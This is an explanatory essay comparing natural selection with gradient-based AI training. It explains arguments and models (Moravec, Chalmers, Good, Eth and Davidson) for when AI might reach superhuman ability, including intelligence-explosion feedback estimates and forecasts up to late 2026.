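# Could deliberate AI research outpace evolution and reach superhuman ability within a human lifetime?

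## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do things people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem, writing a program or planning a project. Biological evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, hundreds of millions of years after the first nervous systems appeared. Since the 1950s, some writers have argued that engineers deliberately trying to build intelligence could reach the human level in far less time and then go beyond it. In one version of this claim, machines reach superhuman ability within a human lifetime.

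Much of the disagreement about this claim is factual, but some of it arises because people use the same terms differently. Two people whose forecasts differ by forty years may have different machines in mind, and "a lifetime" can be counted from different dates.

### Blind search and directed training

*Blind search* means improvement by random variation and selection, with no foresight and no chosen goal. Natural selection changes populations this way. Organisms vary, partly because cells make errors when they copy DNA and partly because sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes. Some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents, so the successful variants become common. Over many generations, small changes accumulate into organs as complex as an eye or a brain. Mutations do not occur because they would be useful, and selection does not favor a change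 in advance because it would help in combination with ten others. Intelligence was not a goal either, and larger brains spread only where their benefits to reproduction outweighed their disadvantages. *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* (Budd, 2015) describes present-day nervous systems as the endpoints of a long series of adaptations, many of which perhaps had little to do with what those systems do now.

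Engineers improve a neural network differently. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers and produces an answer through many layers of multiplication and addition. At the start the weights are random and the answers are nonsense. The designers choose a score to improve, which for a language model is usually the probability the network assigned to the word that actually came next in a piece of text. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change to raise the score and how much difference a small change would make. Computing the whole gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction given, takes fresh examples,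 and repeats the process, often millions of times.

A toy case with two weights, a and b, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the score is S = −(a − 3)² − (b + 1)², which reaches its maximum of zero at a = 3, b = −1. Training starts at a = 0, b = 0, where S = −10. The gradient there is (6, −2), so raising a raises the score, raising b lowers it, and a small change in a has three times the effect of the same change in b. A step of one tenth of the gradient takes the weights to (0.6, −0.2) and the score to −6.4. The next step takes the score to about −4.1. Each step requires only the slope at the current position, not the location of the maximum. Blind search would change the weights at random and keep the changes that raise the score. From this starting point, about half of all small random changes lower the score, and each trial shows only whether one change helped, while the gradient gives a direction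 for every weight.

*Directed training* means changing a system step by step to raise a score that its designers chose. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model attempts a task, a program or a person grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Gradients are the main tool for directed training, but the term also covers methods that don't use them.

Deliberate research and evolution do differ, but less sharply than the two labels suggest. Training also uses chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights, so each training step, like a step of evolution, is taken without looking further ahead. Researchers also find better network designs partly by trying things and keeping what works, although they choose what to try. Nobody has a score for "intelligence", so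 designers train systems on stand-ins, such as predicting text or writing programs that pass tests. How far skill at these stand-ins carries over to everything else is an open question, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

### Four billion years and seventy

All present life descends from one ancestral population, which *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33). That population already had around 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern microbe, so life must be older. *Five Breakthroughs*, an account of brain evolution, reports the prevailing view that nervous systems appeared much later, about 600 million years ago. The date is contested because genetic "clocks", which infer ages from accumulated differences in DNA, give a considerably earlier origin for animals than fossils do. Budd favors the fossil evidence and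 argues for a date in the later part of the Ediacaran, a geological period that ran from about 635 to 540 million years ago.

*Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) pooled genome-based estimates of when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and arrived at about 8.0 million years ago, earlier than the four to seven million that textbooks usually give. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* cites genetic evidence placing the last ancestor that living people share with Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups, between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago.

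The start of AI research is conventionally dated to the summer of 1956, when a workshop met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) set out to find how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, "and improve themselves". They asked for ten men and two months, and thought they might make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer.

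| Starting point | Years before 2026 | Multiple of the age of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of present life | about 4.2 billion | 60 million |
| First nervous systems | about 600 million | 8.6 million |
| Split between human and chimpanzee lines | about 8 million | 110,000 |
| Last ancestor shared with Neanderthals and Denisovans | 550,000 to 765,000 | 8,000 to 11,000 |
| Start of AI research | 70 | 1 |

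Nervous systems have existed for about a seventh of the time since that common ancestor, and the separate human line has existed for little more than one per cent of the time since nervous systems appeared. But years are a poor measure of effort, because evolution acted on enormous numbers of organisms in parallel, and a computer can run many training steps in the time an animal takes to draw breath.

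Writers who want a common unit therefore count computation. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as one multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine is, and total FLOP measures how large a computation is. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day (86,400 seconds) completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because estimates differ widely, people usually compare them by *orders of magnitude*, each of which is a factor of ten. For example, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand.

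### Levels of ability

Forecasts refer to several different levels of ability, and four of them matter most.

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Match people across virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do AI research so well that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Perform at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
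| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The rows are not a strict ranking of ability. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel in only one field, so it could arrive before an AI that matches ordinary people at everything. A top-expert-dominating AI surpasses every individual who has ever lived, since no person is a leading surgeon, tax lawyer and number theorist at once. Whether it counts as "superhuman" depends on whether the comparison is with one person or with the best person in each field.

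Such definitions are vague without a test. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that specialises in AI timelines, provides tests for three levels of ability. A superhuman AI researcher must be able to automate AI research completely. It must also supply as much "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, as an AI project's human research staff would if they were all as good as its best researcher. A top-expert-dominating AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. A superintelligence must outperform the best human at those jobs by twice the margin by which the best human outperforms the median professional. The AI Futures Project concedes that its translation from research ability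 to general ability is very rough.

Forecasts for these levels of ability can differ by decades, as a survey of AI researchers shows. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave even odds on the full automation of all occupations only by 2116. These dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defines both milestones as machines doing the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Some of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how respondents interpreted the question, so anyone who quotes only one date as "when experts expect human-level AI" is making a large, unstated choice. Both milestones also require more than human-level AI as defined above, which has to match people but need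 not be cheaper.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, causes similar trouble. The AI Futures Project uses the term only loosely, for the whole set of milestones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at least met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, and concluded that the field needs clearer milestones whoever was right.

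### How long a lifetime is

A human lifetime is roughly eighty years, but the deadline depends on when we start counting. Someone born in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop began the field, would turn eighty in about 2036, which leaves ten years to reach superhuman ability. A child born in 2026 would turn eighty in about 2106. Of the survey dates, 2047 falls after the first deadline but well before the second, and 2116 falls after both.

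### What AI can do in December 2026

The best AI systems can now do long stretches of intellectual work when a machine can check the results, sometimes beyond anything people had managed, but they are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Also on 20 November, the evaluation group METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR rates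 a task by the time a human expert needs for it. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the leading model in January succeeded about half the time at software tasks of around five hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

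### Three views

Systems with this profile outperform most people, and at times all people, on some tasks, but matching people across virtually all tasks is still beyond them. Opinions about how far they are from that point fall roughly into three groups.

The most general view is that superhuman AI is feasible within a human lifetime. The best-known argument for it is that if undirected evolution produced human intelligence, engineers working toward it deliberately should need far less time. Someone can hold this view without predicting a particular year, because it concerns only what is possible.

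A bolder view is that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years. This argument relies less on evolution than on recent trends and the prospect that AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project begin with a milestone below the four levels, the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep for its coding even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), two of them gave median dates of mid 2028 and mid 2030 for this milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's timelines slightly earlier and added that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

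Others think superhuman AI is decades or more away. Some of them doubt that present methods can supply judgement, or the human ability to learn from few examples and keep learning on the job. Others expect shortages to slow the work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau for lack of data or energy. It considers it equally possible that progress will continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

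These views overlap. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 thinks it is decades away and also that it will come within the lifetime of a child born in 2026. Many forecasters also assign probability to a range of dates. At the end of 2025, one member of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a one-in-ten chance of arriving by mid 2027, even odds by mid 2032, and a one-in-ten chance of arriving only after 2085.

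## The case that deliberate design can outrun evolution

People who think superhuman AI is feasible usually start from the fact that human intelligence arose without a designer. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI researchers to the inventors who tried to build the first flying machines. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that a body heavier than air could fly. The inventors lacked an engine powerful enough for its weight, and once they had one, aircraft far surpassed birds within a few decades. Moravec believed that AI researchers similarly lacked computing power. He estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than the nervous systems of intelligent animals, and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

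Moravec also pointed out that intelligence had evolved more than once. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with a simple net of nerves. Yet he describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes it repeatedly without success, then grips the bowl with three arms and the cork with a fourth, and pulls. Birds separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and some of them do better than most mammals at difficult learning tasks, using parts of the brain that mammals don't have. An ability that has appeared several times from separate starting points probably doesn't depend on a single unlikely accident. This evidence covers only animal intelligence, though, so the further development to the human level may still have been a fluke.

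Moravec's emphasis on computing power drew an immediate objection. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who co-proposed the Dartmouth workshop, expressed doubt that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. It also suggested that the computers of 1976 might be good enough if someone knew how to program them. Both men thought that machines could match people, but they disagreed about whether the missing ingredient was computing power or knowledge of how to program it.

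Moravec argued that engineers can be quicker than evolution because culture is a better way of searching for designs. Suppose a device has 30 parts and each part comes in ten varieties. Testing every combination would take 10³⁰ trials. Designers who can build it in ten stages of three parts, testing each stage separately, need only 10 × 10³ = 10,000 trials. The result will probably be less efficient than the best of the 10³⁰ combinations, but it will work. Moravec noted that evolution also works in stages, from molecules to cells to organs. But people can roughly predict a trial's outcome before running it, and they can borrow from each other, whereas a squid can't acquire a useful gene from a crow. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous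 systems did during our evolution.

### The argument in numbered steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out so that a critic has to say which step is wrong:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

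Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest in building AI, or deliberate efforts to stop it might prevent its development.

Most of the dispute concerns step 2. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the same job much faster. A critic could reply that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, or needed enormous luck. Chalmers therefore adds to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in supernatural help must then reject step 1, and with it ordinary biology. Luck is harder to rule out, because only a species that had evolved intelligence could ask the question, however unlikely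 that outcome was.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies another gap in step 2. Even if intelligence was not especially hard for evolution to find, the inference that engineers can find it too assumes that they are at least roughly as good as evolution at this kind of search. Evolution's success is no evidence for that assumption, so it needs separate support. If that support is strong enough, the appeal to evolution becomes unnecessary, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve problems that evolution never could.

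Even if all three steps hold, they lead only to human-level machines. To go further, Chalmers relies on an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce a genius. Designers can improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer, so he expects machines more intelligent than any human within decades of the first human-level ones. Human ability is unlikely to be a natural ceiling. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, describes the brain as a product of evolution with severe limits on its computing power, speed and memory. Signals travel far faster in computer chips than between neurons, and computers don't face the limit that the birth canal places on brain size. Selection has also had very little time to act on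 skills such as written mathematics, so there may be plenty of room for improvement there.

### Where natural selection is inefficient

People who argue that engineers can search better than evolution usually list natural selection's inefficiencies as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom give most of the items below and cite earlier work by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

Natural selection rewarded intelligence only when it helped animals leave more surviving young, and thicker fur or earlier breeding may help more. Engineers can reward performance on cognitive tasks directly. Legg saw promise in ranking candidates by pure intelligence tests, scored finely enough to reward each small improvement. The advantage is smaller in practice because engineers have to train on proxies for intelligence.

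Intelligence also demands a lot of energy and time from an animal. The adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a child takes many years to become useful to others. If most animals in a species die young, few live long enough to gain more from a greater capacity to learn than they spend on it. Engineers have to pay for electricity, but they can keep an expensive design as long as someone will fund it, and they can make it cheaper later.

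Much of the selection in our past had nothing to do with brains. When a population evolves a defence against a parasite, the parasite evolves a way around it, and after many generations neither side may be better off. Biologists call this a Red Queen race. Much earlier, evolution also had to produce the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Engineers can skip both problems. Legg argued that because nervous systems appeared late, people could retrace the relevant part of evolution in much less time, and with much less computation, than the whole of it took.

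Past failures don't guide new mutations. The same lethal mutation can appear in one embryo after another, and each death removes that copy without making the next one less likely. A population also can't exploit the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects. An engineer who finds that one setting ruins a training run can record the result and avoid both that setting and similar ones.

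Evolution can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse, although a much better design exists further away. In vertebrate eyes, for example, nerve fibres cross the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. As Moravec mentions, an octopus has no blind spot because its optic nerve connects to the back of the retina. A vertebrate lineage could switch to the octopus layout only through many intermediate eyes, and selection would remove the ones that worked badly. Engineers who notice such a trap can start again, search more widely for a while, or provide a series of increasingly difficult tasks that leads around it.

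Finally, selection needs a new generation for every round of results. At 25 years per generation, the human line has had about 320,000 generations in the roughly eight million years since it separated from that of chimpanzees. A training step isn't equivalent to a generation, which tests a whole population over whole lives, but a program that takes three seconds per step completes 320,000 steps in eleven days.

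Evolution had advantages too. Shulman and Bostrom note that it could test animals in the physical world, while engineers have to build simulations or collect data. Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful. According to one hypothesis, our ancestors became intelligent largely because they competed to outwit each other. If so, a race in which neither side gained a lasting lead helped produce human intelligence, and engineers might need to reproduce something like it, perhaps by training programs against copies of themselves.

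### A gradient against a random mutation

A simple case shows how large the advantage of directed training can be. Take the toy score from the previous section and extend it from two weights to a million. Let e₁ be the distance of the first weight from its best value, e₂ that of the second, and so on:

S = −(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²), where d = 1,000,000

Suppose every weight starts one unit from its best value, so that S = −1,000,000. A single step of half the gradient happens to bring all the weights to their best values, which raises S by a million points.

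Now suppose that a mutation changes all the weights at random. In a million dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the best one. Moving a distance t in the random direction changes the score by 2ct − t², where c measures how far that direction points towards the best values. The ideal distance is t = c, which gains c². Averaged over all directions, c² is the total squared error divided by the number of weights, or 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1. A mutation of the ideal size and sign therefore gains about one point on average, 1/d of the gain from the gradient step. Real mutations can't be tailored to each direction in this way. With the best fixed step size, and with every harmful change discarded, they gain about 0.4 points per trial on average.

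If computing a gradient takes as much computation as three evaluations of the score, following the gradient yields roughly 800,000 times as much improvement as blind search for the same computation. Blind search would need about eleven million trials to remove 99% of the error, even if it always used the ideal step size.

This example strongly favours the gradient. For one thing, evolution tests many variants in parallel. The best of a million mutants would gain about 24 points in one generation, which is far short of a million, but sexual reproduction can do better by combining helpful mutations from different individuals. The example's score is also smooth, with a single optimum. When a score has many local optima, a gradient leads only to the nearest one, while a large random jump sometimes reaches a better one.

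Some scores have no usable gradient. A program either passes a test or fails it, and changing one character usually doesn't reveal which changes would bring it closer to passing. Reinforcement learning instead estimates a direction for improvement from many graded attempts, but the estimates are noisy and the attempts require computation.

The number of connections in a brain is also a poor choice for d, because mutations change genes, and a single gene can affect how billions of neurons grow. Evolution therefore searched over far fewer variables than a brain has connections, so we can't calculate how much faster engineers will be just by putting the number of connections into the formula.

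### How much information selection can gather

Information theory gives another measure of evolution's speed. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have sixteen children, of whom only two can survive to reproduce. Selection keeps one child in eight, which takes three halvings and so amounts to three bits. Everything that happened in those sixteen lives affects the next generation's genes only through who reproduced. A language model that predicts each word from a list of 50,000 can get up to 15.6 bits from each word of its training text. It usually gets much less, because most words are partly predictable, but one training step can cover many thousands of words.

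The physicist David MacKay, whose bounds Shulman and Bostrom cite, calculated how much information a population can gain per generation. In his model, a genome has G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If sexual reproduction also reshuffles the parents' genes, the population can gain on the order of √G bits.

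To see where the square root comes from, suppose G = 10,000 and each site is set at random. Individuals will have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half reproduce, those parents have about 40 more good sites than the average. Reshuffling their genes produces offspring that vary around this higher average, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. Without reshuffling, copies of the best individuals take over, and further gains depend on new mutations, most of which are harmful once the genome is already good.

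The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each has four possible forms and can therefore store two bits, so the genome could hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits (G), or 750 megabytes. It probably holds far less, according to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), because much of the sequence is to some degree random. At one bit per generation and one generation per year, selection would have gathered 6 × 10⁸ bits in the 600 million years since the first nervous systems, a tenth of the maximum. At √G, or about 77,000 bits per generation, it could fill the genome in about 80,000 generations.

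These answers differ so much because the models differ. MacKay assumed that the effects of genes on fitness simply add up. In real organisms the effect of one gene often depends on others, and critics consider his higher rate irrelevant to any actual species. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. The information gained in a generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals, or twice that in a sexual population where selection acts on both parents. A large population may gain far less than this limit.

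The small size of the human genome is encouraging for engineers. Whatever instructions are needed to grow a human brain fit into 750 megabytes, along with those for the rest of the body. But short instructions can still be hard to find. For example, trying every possibility for a random 100-bit password would take about 10³⁰ guesses.

### Evolution produced a learner

The same arithmetic leads to the main objection to comparing evolution with training. A human brain has nearly 10¹¹ neurons. Identifying one neuron among that many takes about 37 bits, so listing just one connection per neuron would take about 3.7 × 10¹² bits, some 600 times what the genome could hold, and each neuron has thousands of connections. Genes must therefore supply rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience, and most of what an adult knows comes from a lifetime of learning, much of it from other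 people.

*Limits to Learning*, a forum post on the prospects of AI, treats these processes as layers. Biological evolution slowly adjusts the starting strengths of the connections in the brain, individuals change those strengths as they learn, and culture accumulates what groups have learned. It isn't obvious which layer corresponds to training a neural network:

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime's learning |
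|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the genome | Training the weights | Researchers' work on network designs and training methods |
| Learning during a lifetime | Adapting to examples given while the model is in use | Training the weights |

If training is like evolution, the gradient's advantage over mutation is directly relevant. If training is like learning within a lifetime, the million-weight example is mostly irrelevant, because brains also learn without waiting for mutations. The slow part was evolving the learning rules. Engineers have no gradient that leads to better learning rules in general, so their advantage over evolution in finding them depends on how good they are at research.

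Neither comparison is exact. Training usually starts from random weights, while a newborn animal already has much useful structure, so training has to produce some of what evolution provided as well as some of what an animal learns in childhood. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for how much faster engineers are, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can succeed. Aircraft engineers did not retrace the evolution of birds, and Shulman and Bostrom likewise argue that the evolutionary argument doesn't require engineers to follow evolution's path. Several of natural selection's inefficiencies also apply to its search for learning rules. Whichever column of the table is right, researchers can remember failed designs, abandon dead ends and copy a rival's good ideas.

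Moravec thought that modern humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually, and that culture set them apart. If he was right, a machine would need more than the learning ability of a single human brain to match a modern scientist, who has inherited thousands of years of other people's discoveries. But machines can inherit those discoveries too, because a language model trains on a large part of what people have written down. Once one model has learned something, its owners can run as many copies of it as their computers allow.

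A harder question is whether the skills machines acquire this way carry over to new tasks. Human evolution suggests they might, because our ancestors were never selected for doing calculus or running companies, yet people can do both. Language models are also useful for many tasks besides predicting the next word. But they train on far more text than a child hears before it can speak fluently, which suggests that engineers have yet to match the learning rules evolution produced. Where data is plentiful, engineers can compensate by using more of it. Nobody can supply a million graded attempts at running a company for ten years, however, so a machine would have to learn to do that by transfer from other tasks or from far fewer examples.

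### Feasible, but when?

Moravec and Chalmers accepted much the same argument from evolution but drew very different timetables. Moravec thought the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, so he based his timetable on trends in electronics. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he expected computing power to grow a thousandfold over the next decade, making possible robots with reptile-like senses and movement. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close. He said human-level AI by 2040 would surprise him, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100. He was also cautious because the field had a long record of failed optimistic predictions.

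The argument is compatible with superhuman AI arriving within a human lifetime or later. Chalmers's official conclusion, AI "within centuries", could be true even if no one now alive sees it. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible, even after allowing for the fact that any observers would find that intelligence had evolved in their own past. To predict a particular decade, a forecaster needs separate evidence about how quickly computing power and training methods are improving and how much more improvement is needed.

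## The case for superhuman AI within a few years

The evolutionary argument doesn't establish when AI could reach superhuman ability. People who expect it within a few years also argue that AI could do AI research, so each improvement in AI could bring the next one sooner.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again. According to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth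 century, but nobody did.

Good's argument doesn't establish how far or how fast the process would go. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. An intelligence explosion happens only if the improvements don't dwindle like this, which depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

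Good's argument also works for a narrower machine than the one he defined. A machine that excelled only at AI research could start the process, which is why recent forecasts focus on superhuman AI researchers.

### A model of AI improving AI

Modern versions of the argument often assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed, since a company can improve its software without waiting for factories to make more chips. "Software" here includes network designs, training methods, training data and the programs that help a model use tools. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware after AI has taken over all the research.

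Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

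If ideas run out faster, so that the doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers.

A more general model replaces papers with a growth equation:

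growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, measured by how much cognitive work a fixed set of chips can do. The growth rate is a percentage per year, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.3, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate from a given effort by 19%.

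While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does it, a doubling of S doubles the amount of research that the same chips can perform, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, better software speeds up its own improvement. With illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^0.2, so each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by about 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7, so all the doublings together would take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the two values were swapped, each doubling would take 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time would grow without limit.

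If the first doubling takes one month, the two cases stay close for a while and then separate:

| Total improvement in software | λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (one doubling) | 1 month | 1 month |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 5.8 months | 20 months |
| About 1,000,000 times (20 doublings) | 7.2 months | 8.4 years |

The first case can't run forever, since there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later analysis using a similar model, assumes that this limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI able to do all AI research. The equation also becomes unrealistic before the end, because the twentieth doubling would take about two days, far less than a large training run takes now.

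The AI workforce could be very large from the start, because training a leading model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company able to train such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. They put the doubling time for software efficiency at about six months and guessed that it might fall to one or two months once AI did all the research. But they warned that the first such systems might have to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

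### Estimates of the feedback

Progress would accelerate if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Researchers can estimate r from the period in which people have done the research. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson used a median efficiency gain of 28% a year and workforce growth of about 7% a year, which gives r = 4. They put little trust in that figure because they had to use the number of programmers and computer science graduates as a stand-in for research effort.

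The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields. Its median for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Preliminary work suggested that the value for language models was at least as high as the one for image recognition.

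Eth and Davidson then raised the range to between 1 and 4, because training efficiency doesn't include later refinements to a trained model or abilities that no earlier model had. But past researchers had more computing power every year, and some of their discoveries may have depended on that growth. Computing power would be fixed during a software explosion, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which means progress could either explode or fizzle out. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, finds the evidence for values above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified. It recommends targeted experiments instead.

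*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* quantifies this uncertainty with a model that assumes a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation, and an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. Random draws from these ranges gave about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including the 60% chance of acceleration.

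### Experiments and training time

The most serious obstacle to such a feedback loop is the limited computing power available for experiments. Millions of AI researchers could propose ideas much faster than a fixed set of chips could test them. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method allowed a laptop to train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn from small trials. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also check each experiment for mistakes before it starts, monitor it, and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

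A leading model may also need months of training, and a discovery can't help with the next round of research until a model uses it. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run can shrink to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain to use on a larger model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026, very fast progress after the automation of coding became less likely in its forecasts, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

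In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI. This led Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, to reconsider the feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first step much stronger than he had thought, because a modest rise in general ability seems to have added a lot of labour. He also considers the third step, from effort to better AI, a bit stronger.

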